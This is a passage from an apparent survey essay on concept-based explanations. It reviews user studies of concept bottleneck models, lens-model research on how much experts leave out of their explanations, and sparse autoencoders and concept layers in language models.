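Six concepts are few compared with the 112 in processed CUB. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested longer lists with 125 crowd workers. Participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in photographs of scenes. The interface used their answers to score each of four possible scenes, such as "bedroom", and participants had to work out which one the model had predicted. A separate group saw example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

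| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the concepts a participant marked gave the highest score to the scene the model had predicted. Longer lists of concepts took more time without improving this figure, and even short lists had little advantage over example pictures.

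Participants then chose between explanations that used more concepts and matched the model more often, and simpler ones that matched it less often. Most participants (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. This limit is based mainly on preferences, because the recognition test did not go beyond 32 concepts. People already missed more concepts with 16 than with 8, so builders should treat 32 as a maximum rather than a target.

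A list that people can use may therefore have to be incomplete. A short list doesn't always leave out much information, since a few well-chosen concepts can distinguish many labels. But shortening a list can also remove information needed for the task, as happened with the 22-concept version of CUB.

Alternatively, the model can use a long list of concepts and show only those that matter most for each prediction. That explanation is also partial, but the missing concepts have names, unlike the information in a side channel, so a user who doubts the label can ask to see them.

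### Dermatologists, Blackjack and video games

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) was the main user study of concept bottleneck models before the 2026 experiments. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a model that used 22 concepts. The model was right on seven of the ten images. All the doctors could edit concepts, and half also saw saliency maps.

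Seven of the twelve doctors made edits, 93 in total, but only 14 edits changed the model's label. Doctors who edited were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. The edits generally made the concept values more accurate, but not the model's labels. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently from the doctors. If so, a correct edit can fail to help even when the user has understood the picture.

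The doctors' final diagnosis matched the model's original label on 65.6% of the images where they edited a concept and 81.8% of the others. The lower figure is close to the model's 70% accuracy, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign that editing helps people calibrate their trust. But doctors may have edited mainly where they already disagreed with the model. Also, agreeing with the model 70% of the time is useful only if those are the cases it gets right. The study had no group that worked unaided or saw only the label, so it can't separate the effects of advice, concepts and editing.

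In the other part of the study, 104 people, split into eight groups of 13, played Blackjack with advice from a model. Showing concepts raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Editing brought no significant further gain, and only 23 of the 52 people who could edit did so. The interface used sliders for concepts that were either true or false, which may have confused some players.

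In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) found larger benefits in two games, Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, with 15 people per group. Participants played unaided, then with explanations, then unaided again, and the researchers measured their improvement. The result shows that concepts can teach people a skill, but it provides little evidence about whether a concept list helps someone judge a particular piece of advice. Participants also could not edit the concepts.

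### Doctors who used concept explanations

The largest of these clinical studies is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). The system checked for characteristics that dermatologists use and diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two signs of it, so the diagnosis depended only on named concepts. In three successive phases, 116 clinicians diagnosed skin images without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with both its diagnosis and its explanation.

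The clinicians' balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnosis. Adding the explanation brought it to 73.2%, which was not a significant further increase. But the explanation raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. If the study had measured only trust and confidence, the explanation would have looked successful.

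When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. This increase was not significant either, but the data are compatible with anything from a small decrease to a rise of 11 percentage points, so the study can't rule out a substantial increase in reliance on wrong advice.

A follow-up did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the system's label alone. At least two weeks later they diagnosed the same images with the label and an explanation, and their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse.

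This system is closer to a model with a side channel. To make it more accurate, the researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the named characteristics, so the diagnosis no longer had to follow from the characteristics. The screen also showed only the explanation in which the system was most confident. Doctors did better with this explanation even though it did not fully account for the system's diagnosis. But they all saw the explained version last, after they had already diagnosed the images once, and no group used a strict model for comparison.

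The other clinical studies are small and often rely on ratings. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found six evaluations of concept explanations. In the largest, 46 clinicians from six hospitals judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. Another gave seven radiologists interactive concepts for prostate scans and reported better scoring accuracy, understanding and trust.

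### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

People can rely too much on other kinds of explanation, such as citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how 46 physicians responded to advice with and without a supporting citation. When their own answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the advice 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When their own answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share who kept their answer fell from 92% without a citation to 35% with one. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, but the physicians clearly did not use the citations to filter out bad advice.

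*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

Expertise may partly protect people from over-relying on AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that users find highly reassuring.

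A partial concept explanation could reassure people in this way. Suppose a side channel responds to the landscape and labels a raven as a crow. A user who checks the explanation "black wings, large" will find both features in the photograph. This seems to confirm the label, but neither feature distinguishes a crow from a raven.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests that situation properly. The models in Bogani and colleagues' experiments were strict, and their short lists left out very little. The true concept values alone were enough to label 93% of the emails and all the sparrows correctly. The researchers also removed the senders' addresses from the emails, because participants could have used them to spot fraud without the model. The results therefore apply to short, nearly complete lists. The researchers did warn participants that the same combination of concepts could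 lead to different labels, because the model also used how strongly it detected each concept, but this hidden information was still about the named concepts.

Researchers could test explanations that omit a side channel by using an incomplete concept set and one model whose side channel they can switch off. The model would be strict with the channel off and leaky with it on. Its concept scores would be the same either way, so participants would see identical explanations from both versions.

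When the two versions also give the same label, their screens are identical, so participants can't respond differently unless they know which version they are using. The items must therefore include cases where the labels differ.

| Strict label | Leaky label | What the item tests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Whether a warning makes people doubt good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Whether people accept a right label that the concepts don't fully support |
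| Right | Wrong | Whether people notice that the side channel has misled the model |
| Wrong | Wrong | Whether people can overrule either version |

Equal numbers of each kind of item would make the comparisons precise but would not reflect normal use. If the side channel corrects 25 labels in 100 and makes 5 wrong, the researchers should give the items it corrects five times as much weight as the items it makes wrong when they estimate overall accuracy. Otherwise the leaky version would look worse than it is.

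Half the participants given each version would also see a notice about what the explanation leaves out. The notice for the strict version could say that the listed features don't always separate the two labels. The notice for the leaky version could say that the label also depends on unlisted information, and that 30 labels in 100 would change without it. The Sidechannel Independence Score provides this number.

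Showing the concept-only label beside the leaky one, as suggested earlier, would be more specific, but it needs its own test because more detail could make matters worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overruled wrong advice less often after the advice was split into separate parts.

Emails would suit this experiment if the senders' addresses stayed visible. The researchers could shorten the concept list until it was clearly incomplete and let the side channel use the address. Participants would then see the information missing from the list and, like the oncologist in the earlier example, might count it twice. The notice should make that mistake less common.

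The experiment also needs an unaided group, a group with only the written guide, and a label-only group for each version. With the four explanation groups, that makes eight. At 85 people each, the group size Bogani and colleagues aimed for, the experiment would need 680 participants, slightly fewer than their two studies combined. It could avoid the self-selection problem by requiring everyone who sees concepts to confirm or change each one before answering. The label-only groups could mark the same features themselves, so that they look at each item just as carefully.

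Espinosa Zarlenga's case for leaky models would be much stronger if people made better decisions with the leaky version and still caught most of the labels that its side channel had made wrong. If they accepted those labels because the listed concepts were correct, the explanation would be falsely reassuring them. In that case, a builder could still use the side channel, but only with a notice that tests had shown to prevent this mistake, or without presenting the concept list as the reason for the label.

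## Comparing the model's explanations with those of human experts

Espinosa Zarlenga defends partial explanations partly by pointing out that experts give them too. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Experts explain their judgements by naming some of the relevant concepts and leaving out others.
2. People find such explanations useful.
3. A leaky model explains its predictions in the same way.
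4. Its explanations are therefore useful too.

This argument appears in a single sentence of the position paper, with no evidence about experts cited there. Psychologists and philosophers have studied every part of the argument, though mostly without AI in mind.

### The lens model

To find out how much experts leave out, we need to measure how far their judgements follow from cues that someone can list. Psychologists have used the lens model for this since the 1950s. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that people cannot directly observe what they are judging, so they infer it from imperfect cues, which act like a lens. In a 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists each judged the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's judgements and the patients' scores on a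 standard IQ test was 0.47.

The researcher fits two linear regressions to the same cues, one predicting the truth (here, the test score) and the other predicting the person's judgement. The lens model equation then splits the person's accuracy into two parts:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, or achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- R_e is the correlation between the truth and the regression's prediction of it, so it measures how much the cues reveal about the truth.
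- R_s is the same thing for the judgements. It is high if the person uses the cues in a steady, roughly linear way.
- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high if the person gives the cues the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions miss. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, call it unmodelled knowledge. It rises above zero if the person knows something useful that the listed cues don't capture, or combines the cues in a useful way that a linear formula can't express.

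In the two-feature bird example, a birdwatcher always recognises species A, which has a striped chest and a yellow eyebrow, but explains every identification with "striped chest". If the chest is the only listed cue, R_e and R_s are both 0.58, and G and C are both 1. The equation gives 1 = 0.33 + 0.67, so the named cue accounts for a third of the birdwatcher's achievement and the unnamed eyebrow for the rest.

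A second birdwatcher rules out birds with plain chests and tosses a coin for the others. Like the first, this birdwatcher says "striped chest" and has an R_s of 0.58, but C is 0 and achievement is only 0.33. A low R_s therefore means that something besides a linear use of the listed cues affected the judgement, and C helps to show whether it was knowledge or guesswork.

The equation can't show how the person reached the judgement. Someone who read the species off a ring on the bird's leg would get the same numbers as the first birdwatcher without looking at its chest. The copying model is similar, because its side channel works out the species by itself. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* makes the related criticism that regression studies of this kind came to focus on people's accuracy instead of the underlying process.

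### How much experts leave out

The largest set of results comes from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008), a meta-analysis of 249 judgement tasks from 86 papers. The first column below gives its averages, as quoted in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011). The other columns come from a working-paper version (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which covers a slightly different set of 259 tasks with almost 320,000 judgements.

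| Term | All tasks, 2008 | Experts, 2007 | Novices, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Predictability of the truth, R_e | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Predictability of the judgement, R_s | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Matching, G | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Unmodelled knowledge, C | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The range for C in the first column is a 95% confidence interval for the mean.

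Squaring R_s gives the share of the variation in people's judgements that the cues account for, which is about 66%. The share is much the same for experts. At first sight, this supports the claim that experts' explanations are partial, because even an expert who named every cue on the researcher's list would leave about a third of the variation in their judgements unexplained.

But much of that third is inconsistency. People often judge the same case differently on different occasions, and nobody would want an explanation to include that. Karelaia and Hogarth estimated how well each person would do if replaced by the linear model of their judgements, which uses only the listed cues and always uses them in the same way. Average achievement rose from 0.55 to 0.64, so the parts of people's judgements that the model left out made them less accurate overall. Among experts the gain was only 0.01,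 which suggests that their unlisted knowledge improved their judgements about as much as their inconsistency worsened them. These gains may be somewhat too high, because the models weren't tested on new cases.

Leaving out the unnamed part of a person's judgement usually reduces its accuracy only slightly, but the unnamed part of a leaky concept model can account for much of the model's accuracy. The strict bird model was about 26 percentage points less accurate than the leaky one, though missing information explains only part of that gap.

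The equation gives a rough estimate of how much the experts' unlisted knowledge contributes. With the averages in the table, C contributes about 0.06 of the experts' total of 0.48 (13%) and about 0.01 of the novices' total of 0.54 (2%).

The true figure for a radiologist or a birdwatcher is probably higher. In most of these tasks, researchers gave people a list of cue values, so people had little other information to use, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed C was zero when an experimental paper didn't report it. C averaged 0.13 in the 40 tasks where people had to find or assess the cues themselves, as someone reading a scan does, compared with 0.03 where they received them. Karelaia and Hogarth take the difference as a sign that the judges in those 40 tasks used information the investigators had left out. However, only 27 tasks involved experts, and linear models also miss some uses of named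 cues. For example, a linear model will predict a doctor's judgments less well if the doctor relies on one sign when it is visible and on another when it isn't than if the doctor always combines both.

### Naming the wrong reasons

The researchers chose the cues in these studies, so R_s doesn't measure how much of a judgement an expert would explain if asked. Research on lie detection comes closer to measuring this, because some studies ask people how they spot a liar and others record which behaviour correlates with being judged a liar.

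When researchers surveyed 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact or otherwise give themselves away with their gaze. Hartwig and Bond combined the studies of actual judgements and found that eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with being judged deceptive, which amounts to about 2% of the variation. Seeming incompetent (0.59) and seeming ambivalent (0.49) mattered far more, and people seldom mention either. Lie-catchers do poorly overall, with an accuracy correlation of 0.21, which the lens model equation splits as

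0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93,

for R_e, R_s and G in that order, assuming that C is zero. G is very high, so people weight the available cues well, and accuracy is low mainly because behaviour reveals so little about lying. With more typical values of C, the estimate of G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still good. People use the cues better than they describe them.

Giving a reason that hardly affected a decision is worse than leaving a reason out. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that such mistakes are common. In one experiment they review, participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after being led to believe the choice was theirs. Their opinions moved towards the essay's position, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Participants in a control group remembered correctly. In another experiment,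 people with a fear of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing a calm heartbeat that they believed was their own. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, yet reported no less fear.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their own judgements often don't observe the cause. Instead, these people name a plausible cause, and they are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. If this applies to experts, a radiologist's explanation should be most reliable for textbook signs, such as bone spurs, and least reliable for influences that no textbook lists.

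The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended some verbal reports, especially those given while thinking aloud during a task. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats their view as typical of one side in a polarised debate about introspection. Even on this more favourable view, a reason that an expert gives afterwards deserves less confidence than one given while looking at the scan.

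Experts sometimes can't name anything behind a correct judgement. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases even when viewing the mammogram of the opposite breast*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists separated normal from abnormal images at a level equivalent to about 69% correct, where guessing would give 50%, but they located the abnormality no better than chance. They also beat chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. This shows that trained people can pick up a useful signal that they can't put into words, which is the human counterpart of a side channel. In an ordinary diagnosis, though, radiologists look for much longer and can usually say what they see.

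The first premise therefore holds, and if anything it understates the flaws in experts' explanations. Experts leave things out, and they also sometimes give reasons that had little to do with their judgement. A concept model could easily be more faithful than that. Whether matching this standard makes its explanations useful depends on why people value experts' explanations.

### When leaving things out does no harm

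The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known reason to accept incomplete explanations. In "Causal Explanation" (1986), he argued that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each of which has its own causes. Nobody could list them all, but someone who mentions only the ice has still explained something.

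On this account, an explanation can be as short as one likes, but what it names must have helped cause the event. The eyebrow model uses the chest score for every bird, so "striped chest" is a true partial explanation of its labels. The same explanation would be false for a model that showed this concept but recognised species A by the water behind it and ignored the chest.

The copying model is harder to judge because its side channel detects the stripes separately. The stripes on the bird therefore helped cause the label, but the score on the screen did not. A user who only wants to know whether the stripes mattered gets a true answer, even though correcting the score doesn't change the label.

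An explanation also needs more than truth to be useful. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2019) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. People rarely expect to hear all the causes. The person explaining selects one or two, based on what the listener already knows and wants to know. People usually ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another.

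A fixed list of the most important concepts stays the same whichever comparison the user has in mind. In the earlier example, the model explained its prediction of a crow with "black wings, large". Those concepts explain well why the bird is a crow rather than a gull, but they don't explain why it is a crow rather than a raven. A birdwatcher asked about the raven would talk about the tail instead.

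If the label predictor is linear, a builder can address this by showing how much each concept contributes to the difference between the top two labels' scores. Suppose the model scores "crow" 1.5 higher than "raven", and that "black wings" adds 2 to both scores and "large" adds 1 to both (measuring every input from its average value). These two concepts top the list of reasons for "crow", but they contribute nothing to the difference. If no other named concept contributes to it, the side channel supplied all 1.5. The display would then show that the named concepts don't separate the two labels, which is what someone unsure between a crow and a raven needs to know. This comparison takes very little computation, though it would need testing with users like any other explanation.

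There is also some evidence that partial information about cues helps people learn. Karelaia and Hogarth compared kinds of feedback in studies where people practised a judgement task over many trials. Information about how the cues relate to the outcome improved people's use of the cues. Telling people the right answers or describing their own strategies to them had no detectable effect after adjusting for initial performance and differences between the tasks. This favours explanations from which people can learn true relations, such as which chest pattern goes with which sparrow. A model's weights describe the model, so a user can learn about birds from them only to the extent that the model has learned the right relations.

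The second premise is therefore true only under certain conditions. People have good reason to value a partial explanation if it names real causes and is relevant to their question. But they may also value one that does neither, as happened when dermatologists became more confident without a significant gain in accuracy.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The third premise, that a leaky model explains the way an expert does, is the weakest. Both omit things, but for different reasons, and a listener has different ways of finding out what each has left out.

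Experts usually leave out what the listener already knows or doesn't need, and listeners rely on this. When a birdwatcher explains an identification by mentioning only the bird's chest, we assume the birdwatcher left out nothing more important. If the identification had come from a ring on the bird's leg, we would expect to hear about the ring. Radiologists who have a vague sense that something is wrong can also say so.

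A model's concept list leaves out whatever nobody annotated, whether that is trivial or the main reason for the label. Users who treat the list like a colleague's explanation will assume that whatever is missing matters less than what is listed. With the incomplete list of bird concepts, that assumption would probably be wrong for at least a quarter of the photographs.

An expert can also answer questions. A surgeon can ask a radiologist, "Would you still call this a tumour if the edge were smooth?" The radiologist can answer, or can look again and notice something new. Nisbett and Wilson's findings are a reason to be cautious about the answer, since it may be just a plausible theory of what the radiologist would do. With a concept model, the user can test this directly by changing the concept's score and seeing whether the label changes. But if the label stays the same, the user can't tell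 whether the concept doesn't matter or the side channel has already supplied the same information.

Human experts, unlike models, can also be held responsible for their explanations. A doctor who gives bad reasons for a bad decision may have to defend them to a patient, a hospital or a court, and so has a motive to be careful. Responsibility for a model's explanations falls on the people who built it or chose to use it, who may not know what the side channel responds to. This difference has limits, because people can answer only for errors that come to light. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann note that physicians often never learn whether they were right, since patients go elsewhere or don't return.

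The model is clearly better in one respect, since its reliance on unnamed information is often easier to measure. Builders can switch off many kinds of side channel, run the model again on thousands of pictures, and report the Sidechannel Independence Score. Nobody can switch off a radiologist's intuition and ask for the diagnosis again, so no radiologist could truthfully report that 30 of their last 100 diagnoses depended on something they hadn't mentioned. Researchers who want to know how much of a radiologist's judgement the named signs account for must collect many judgements (experts in the lens model studies made 110 each on average), and even then they can't precisely separate intuition from inconsistency.

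The position paper defines intervenability by whether a model given the true concept values makes the prediction an expert would make from them. This is an odd test when the concept list is incomplete. An expert who knew only that a bird had a striped chest would give species A a 50% chance, while the eyebrow model gives a definite and correct answer because it has also seen the photograph. For a fair comparison, the expert would need to see the photograph too. In practice, the tests compare the model with the dataset's labels, and the comparison of largest weights was between the leaky model and a strict model, so neither shows that the model reasons as an expert does.

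### Should machines meet a higher standard?

Someone who accepts all these differences might still object that critics of leakage ask more of machines than of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. When a judge or an official explains a decision, we expect to hear what the person believed and was trying to do, not what happened in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms should give similar explanations, and that demanding much more detail sets an unrealistically high standard.

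Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that a double standard is sometimes right. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and apply the argument to automated transport.

Both sides are partly right about concept models, because "more transparent" can mean two things. One is that the explanation must name everything the prediction depended on. No radiologist meets that standard, and if explanations had to meet it to be useful, few medical explanations would qualify. The objection of Zerilli and colleagues therefore succeeds against this demand.

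The other demand is that the builder measure how much the explanation leaves out and tell the user. We don't ask this of people either, because they can't do it, but it seems reasonable to ask it of the builder of a model. If the model has a side channel, the measurement takes little more than a second run of the label predictor. A model's mistakes can also spread further than a person's. Thousands of hospitals might use copies of one model, and a mistake in its side channel would then recur in all of them, whereas the odd habits of radiologists differ from one to the next.

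Some models' explanations would fail even the standard we apply to human experts. If a doctor took a diagnosis from a colleague's note but justified it by citing bone spurs, we would call the justification dishonest or at least misleading, even if the diagnosis was correct. The same criticism applies to a model that copies its label from a side channel and presents correct concept scores as its reasons.

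### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine offers another comparison that may seem to support using leaky models. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it works, and that they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although it is still uncertain how it works. Evidence that these treatments work justifies their use. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, carefully testing a system's accuracy can matter more than being able to explain its results.

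This is a strong argument for allowing an accurate model with a side channel, and against rejecting unnamed information in medicine on principle. But it doesn't show that the model's *explanations* are useful. If good trials are enough to justify the model, they justify it with or without a concept list. A doctor who prescribes lithium can say openly that nobody is sure why it works. A leaky model's list of concepts is less open than that unless it comes with a notice that the label also depends on information nobody has named.

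The comparison with drugs also depends on what the trials covered. A side channel that has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner may fail at another hospital, even if the patients are similar. The builder would then have to retest the model wherever the equipment or the patients differ, given London's emphasis on testing.

### Checking whether a model omits what experts omit

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument would be stronger if the part of a model's prediction that named concepts don't explain resembled the same part of an expert's judgement. No study described here has tested this, but researchers could begin with a method based on the lens model. They would give experts and a model the same few hundred images, with independently annotated concepts. They would then use those concepts to fit one regression to the experts' judgements and another to the model's predictions, and correlate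 the residuals. This correlation is the lens model's C term, with the model's prediction in place of the truth.

A correlation near zero would suggest that the model's unnamed information has little in common with what experts sense but don't say. A high correlation would be harder to interpret. If most birds of species A are photographed over water, a birdwatcher who uses the eyebrow and a model that uses the water will agree on most birds, and the unnamed parts of their judgments will correlate even though they use different features. The comparison should therefore include many images in which the suspected shortcut and the real feature indicate different species, such as a bird with a yellow eyebrow in a dry field. Having experts think aloud as they look would also help, because they may name some of what the regression misses, and the builder could then add it to the concept list.

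Human experts give useful explanations that leave things out, so a leaky model's explanation doesn't have to name everything to be worth having. But this doesn't show that a particular model's explanations are worth having. When an expert leaves something out, we can usually assume that the reasons given played some part in the decision and that the expert would have mentioned anything more important. Neither assumption is safe for a leaky model. Instead of relying on them, a builder can test whether changing the named concepts changes the label, and measure how often the unnamed information decides it.

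## Partial concept explanations of large language models

Someone building a bird classifier can try to list the features that separate 200 species. A large language model predicts the next word of any text, so it may need concepts from recipes, legal letters or proofs. If Y is the next word, X the text so far and C the named concepts, I(Y;X|C) will be above zero for any list that people could write, meaning that the text contains information about the next word that the named concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga calls concept sets extracted from large general-purpose models "inherently incomplete" and thinks the argument for benign leakage is strongest for such sets.

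Every explanation of a language model based on concepts therefore leaves something unexplained. Researchers have tried finding concepts in a trained model and building a concept layer into the model.

### Finding concepts after training

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, its internal activity, which changes from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites this activity as a sum of a few parts called features. It works as follows:

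1. The researcher runs the language model on a large amount of text and records its activity, x, at one layer.
2. The SAE converts x into scores for thousands or even millions of features, nearly all of them zero for any given word.
3. It multiplies each score, f_i, by a fixed direction, d_i, and adds up the results to reconstruct x.
4. Training reduces the difference between x and its reconstruction while keeping the number of active features small.
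5. A person or another AI model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives it a name.

The reconstruction is never perfect, so the full equation is

x = b + Σ f_i·d_i + e,

where b is a constant and e is the error term, which holds whatever the features missed. Adding e back restores the original activity exactly. Like a side channel in an image model, it carries information that has no name.

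Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of research posts, applied the method to a tiny one-layer model in October 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024.

### Building a concept layer into the model

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) tried a strict design and one with a side channel. The strict models classify texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. ChatGPT proposed 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, and a smaller model scored how similar each training text was to each concept. The strict models were about as accurate as opaque classifiers.

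However, that accuracy depended on a correction to the concept scores. If a concept belonged to a different label from the text's, Sun and colleagues set its training score to zero. "Overpriced" suggests a negative review, so a positive review that complained about the price scored zero on that concept. The correction raised accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, but it also made the concept scores depend on the label, much as the majority vote did for the birds in CUB. The models' accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts were sufficient.

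A concept layer alone was not enough to generate text. Knowing that a text is sports news makes some words more likely but doesn't determine the next one. Sun and colleagues therefore placed a layer of unlabelled units beside the concept units, and a final linear layer combined both to predict the next word.

As with Hybrid CBMs, the final layer may not use the concepts. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to predict the concepts from the unlabelled units, while training those units to reduce its accuracy to chance. This adversarial training removes concept information from the unlabelled units, whereas L_int rewards them for supplying information that the concepts lack.

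They tested the result by setting one concept unit to a high value and the others to zero, then checking whether the generated text matched the chosen concept. The concepts were the datasets' own labels.

| Dataset | Concepts | Text matched the chosen concept: with / without adversarial training | Concept recognised in a given text: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 82% / 57% | 96.4% / 96.8% |
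| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 95% / 69% | 98.6% / 98.3% |
| AGnews (news) | 4 | 85% / 52% | 94.4% / 94.2% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia) | 14 | 76% / 21% | 99.2% / 99.3% |

Without adversarial training, the models recognised concepts equally well but used them much less. The film-review model was barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Concept accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The table also gives little information about the remainder, since a set of at most 14 concepts can account for only a small part of the wording, however well it controls the topic.

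Later work increased the number of concepts. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes a way to insert concept layers anywhere in an existing language model without adding learned parameters. Steerling-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, was trained with a concept layer from the start. Its developer, Guide Labs, used an automatic annotator to label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with about 33,000 concepts. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model also learned about 100,000 concepts of its own.

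*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) sets out what happens at the concept layer. The model compares its internal state with the known and discovered concepts, keeps some of them and combines their vectors. It removes this combination from the state to get the residual, then adds the concepts back. The score for each possible next word, y, is then an exact sum:

score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

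where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the contribution of the residual.

When the named and unnamed parts of an explanation sum exactly to the model's score, a user can see how much of the score comes from the unnamed part. But an exact sum isn't evidence that the concepts are good ones. If a model subtracts even a meaningless vector from its state and then adds it back, the parts still sum to the original state. A sparse autoencoder's features and error term add up exactly for the same reason. The explanation's usefulness depends on how much the unnamed part contributes to the score.

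### How large is the remainder?

Researchers measure the remainder in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same model.

Reconstruction error is the share of the activity's squared length that the features miss. Suppose a language model has read a description of a bird and is about to write "crow" or "raven". An SAE finds the feature "black wings" with a score of 3 and the feature "large" with a score of 4, leaving an error term of length 1 that represents the shape of the tail. If the three directions are at right angles, the reconstruction error is 1/(9 + 16 + 1), or about 4%. If each named feature has a weight of 0.1 in the model's preference for "crow" over "raven" and the tail has a weight of 2, the features contribute 0.7 and the error term contributes 2. About 74% of the preference for "crow" then comes from the 4% that the SAE missed.

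A low reconstruction error shows that the features describe most of the activity, but not that they explain a particular answer. A large error can also have no effect on the answer.

The drop in the model's performance is closer to what a user cares about. To measure it, researchers discard the error term, let the model continue from the reconstruction alone, and record how much its loss (the cross-entropy of its next-word predictions) rises. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

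Many papers made the increase in loss look much smaller by reporting "loss recovered", which compares the model's loss when a layer's activity is replaced by the SAE's reconstruction with its loss when that activity is set to zero. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the SAE and 12 with zeros. The SAE has then recovered (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2.0), or 98%, of the loss. But setting the activity to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction would score well.

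The same rise in loss, from 2.0 to 2.2, looks worse when converted into computing power. If loss can't fall below 1.7, and the part above 1.7 shrinks with the 0.15 power of training compute, roughly as in the scaling laws Bushnaq used, the rise is equivalent to training the model with about a thirtieth of the compute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that such conversions are uncertain because the right scaling curve is hard to find. Nanda also guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

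That guess is reasonable, because the loss is an average over all words. An SAE that missed most obscure place names could still have a good feature for flattery. For the same reason, a small average loss doesn't guarantee that the features cover a rare behaviour an investigator is looking for.

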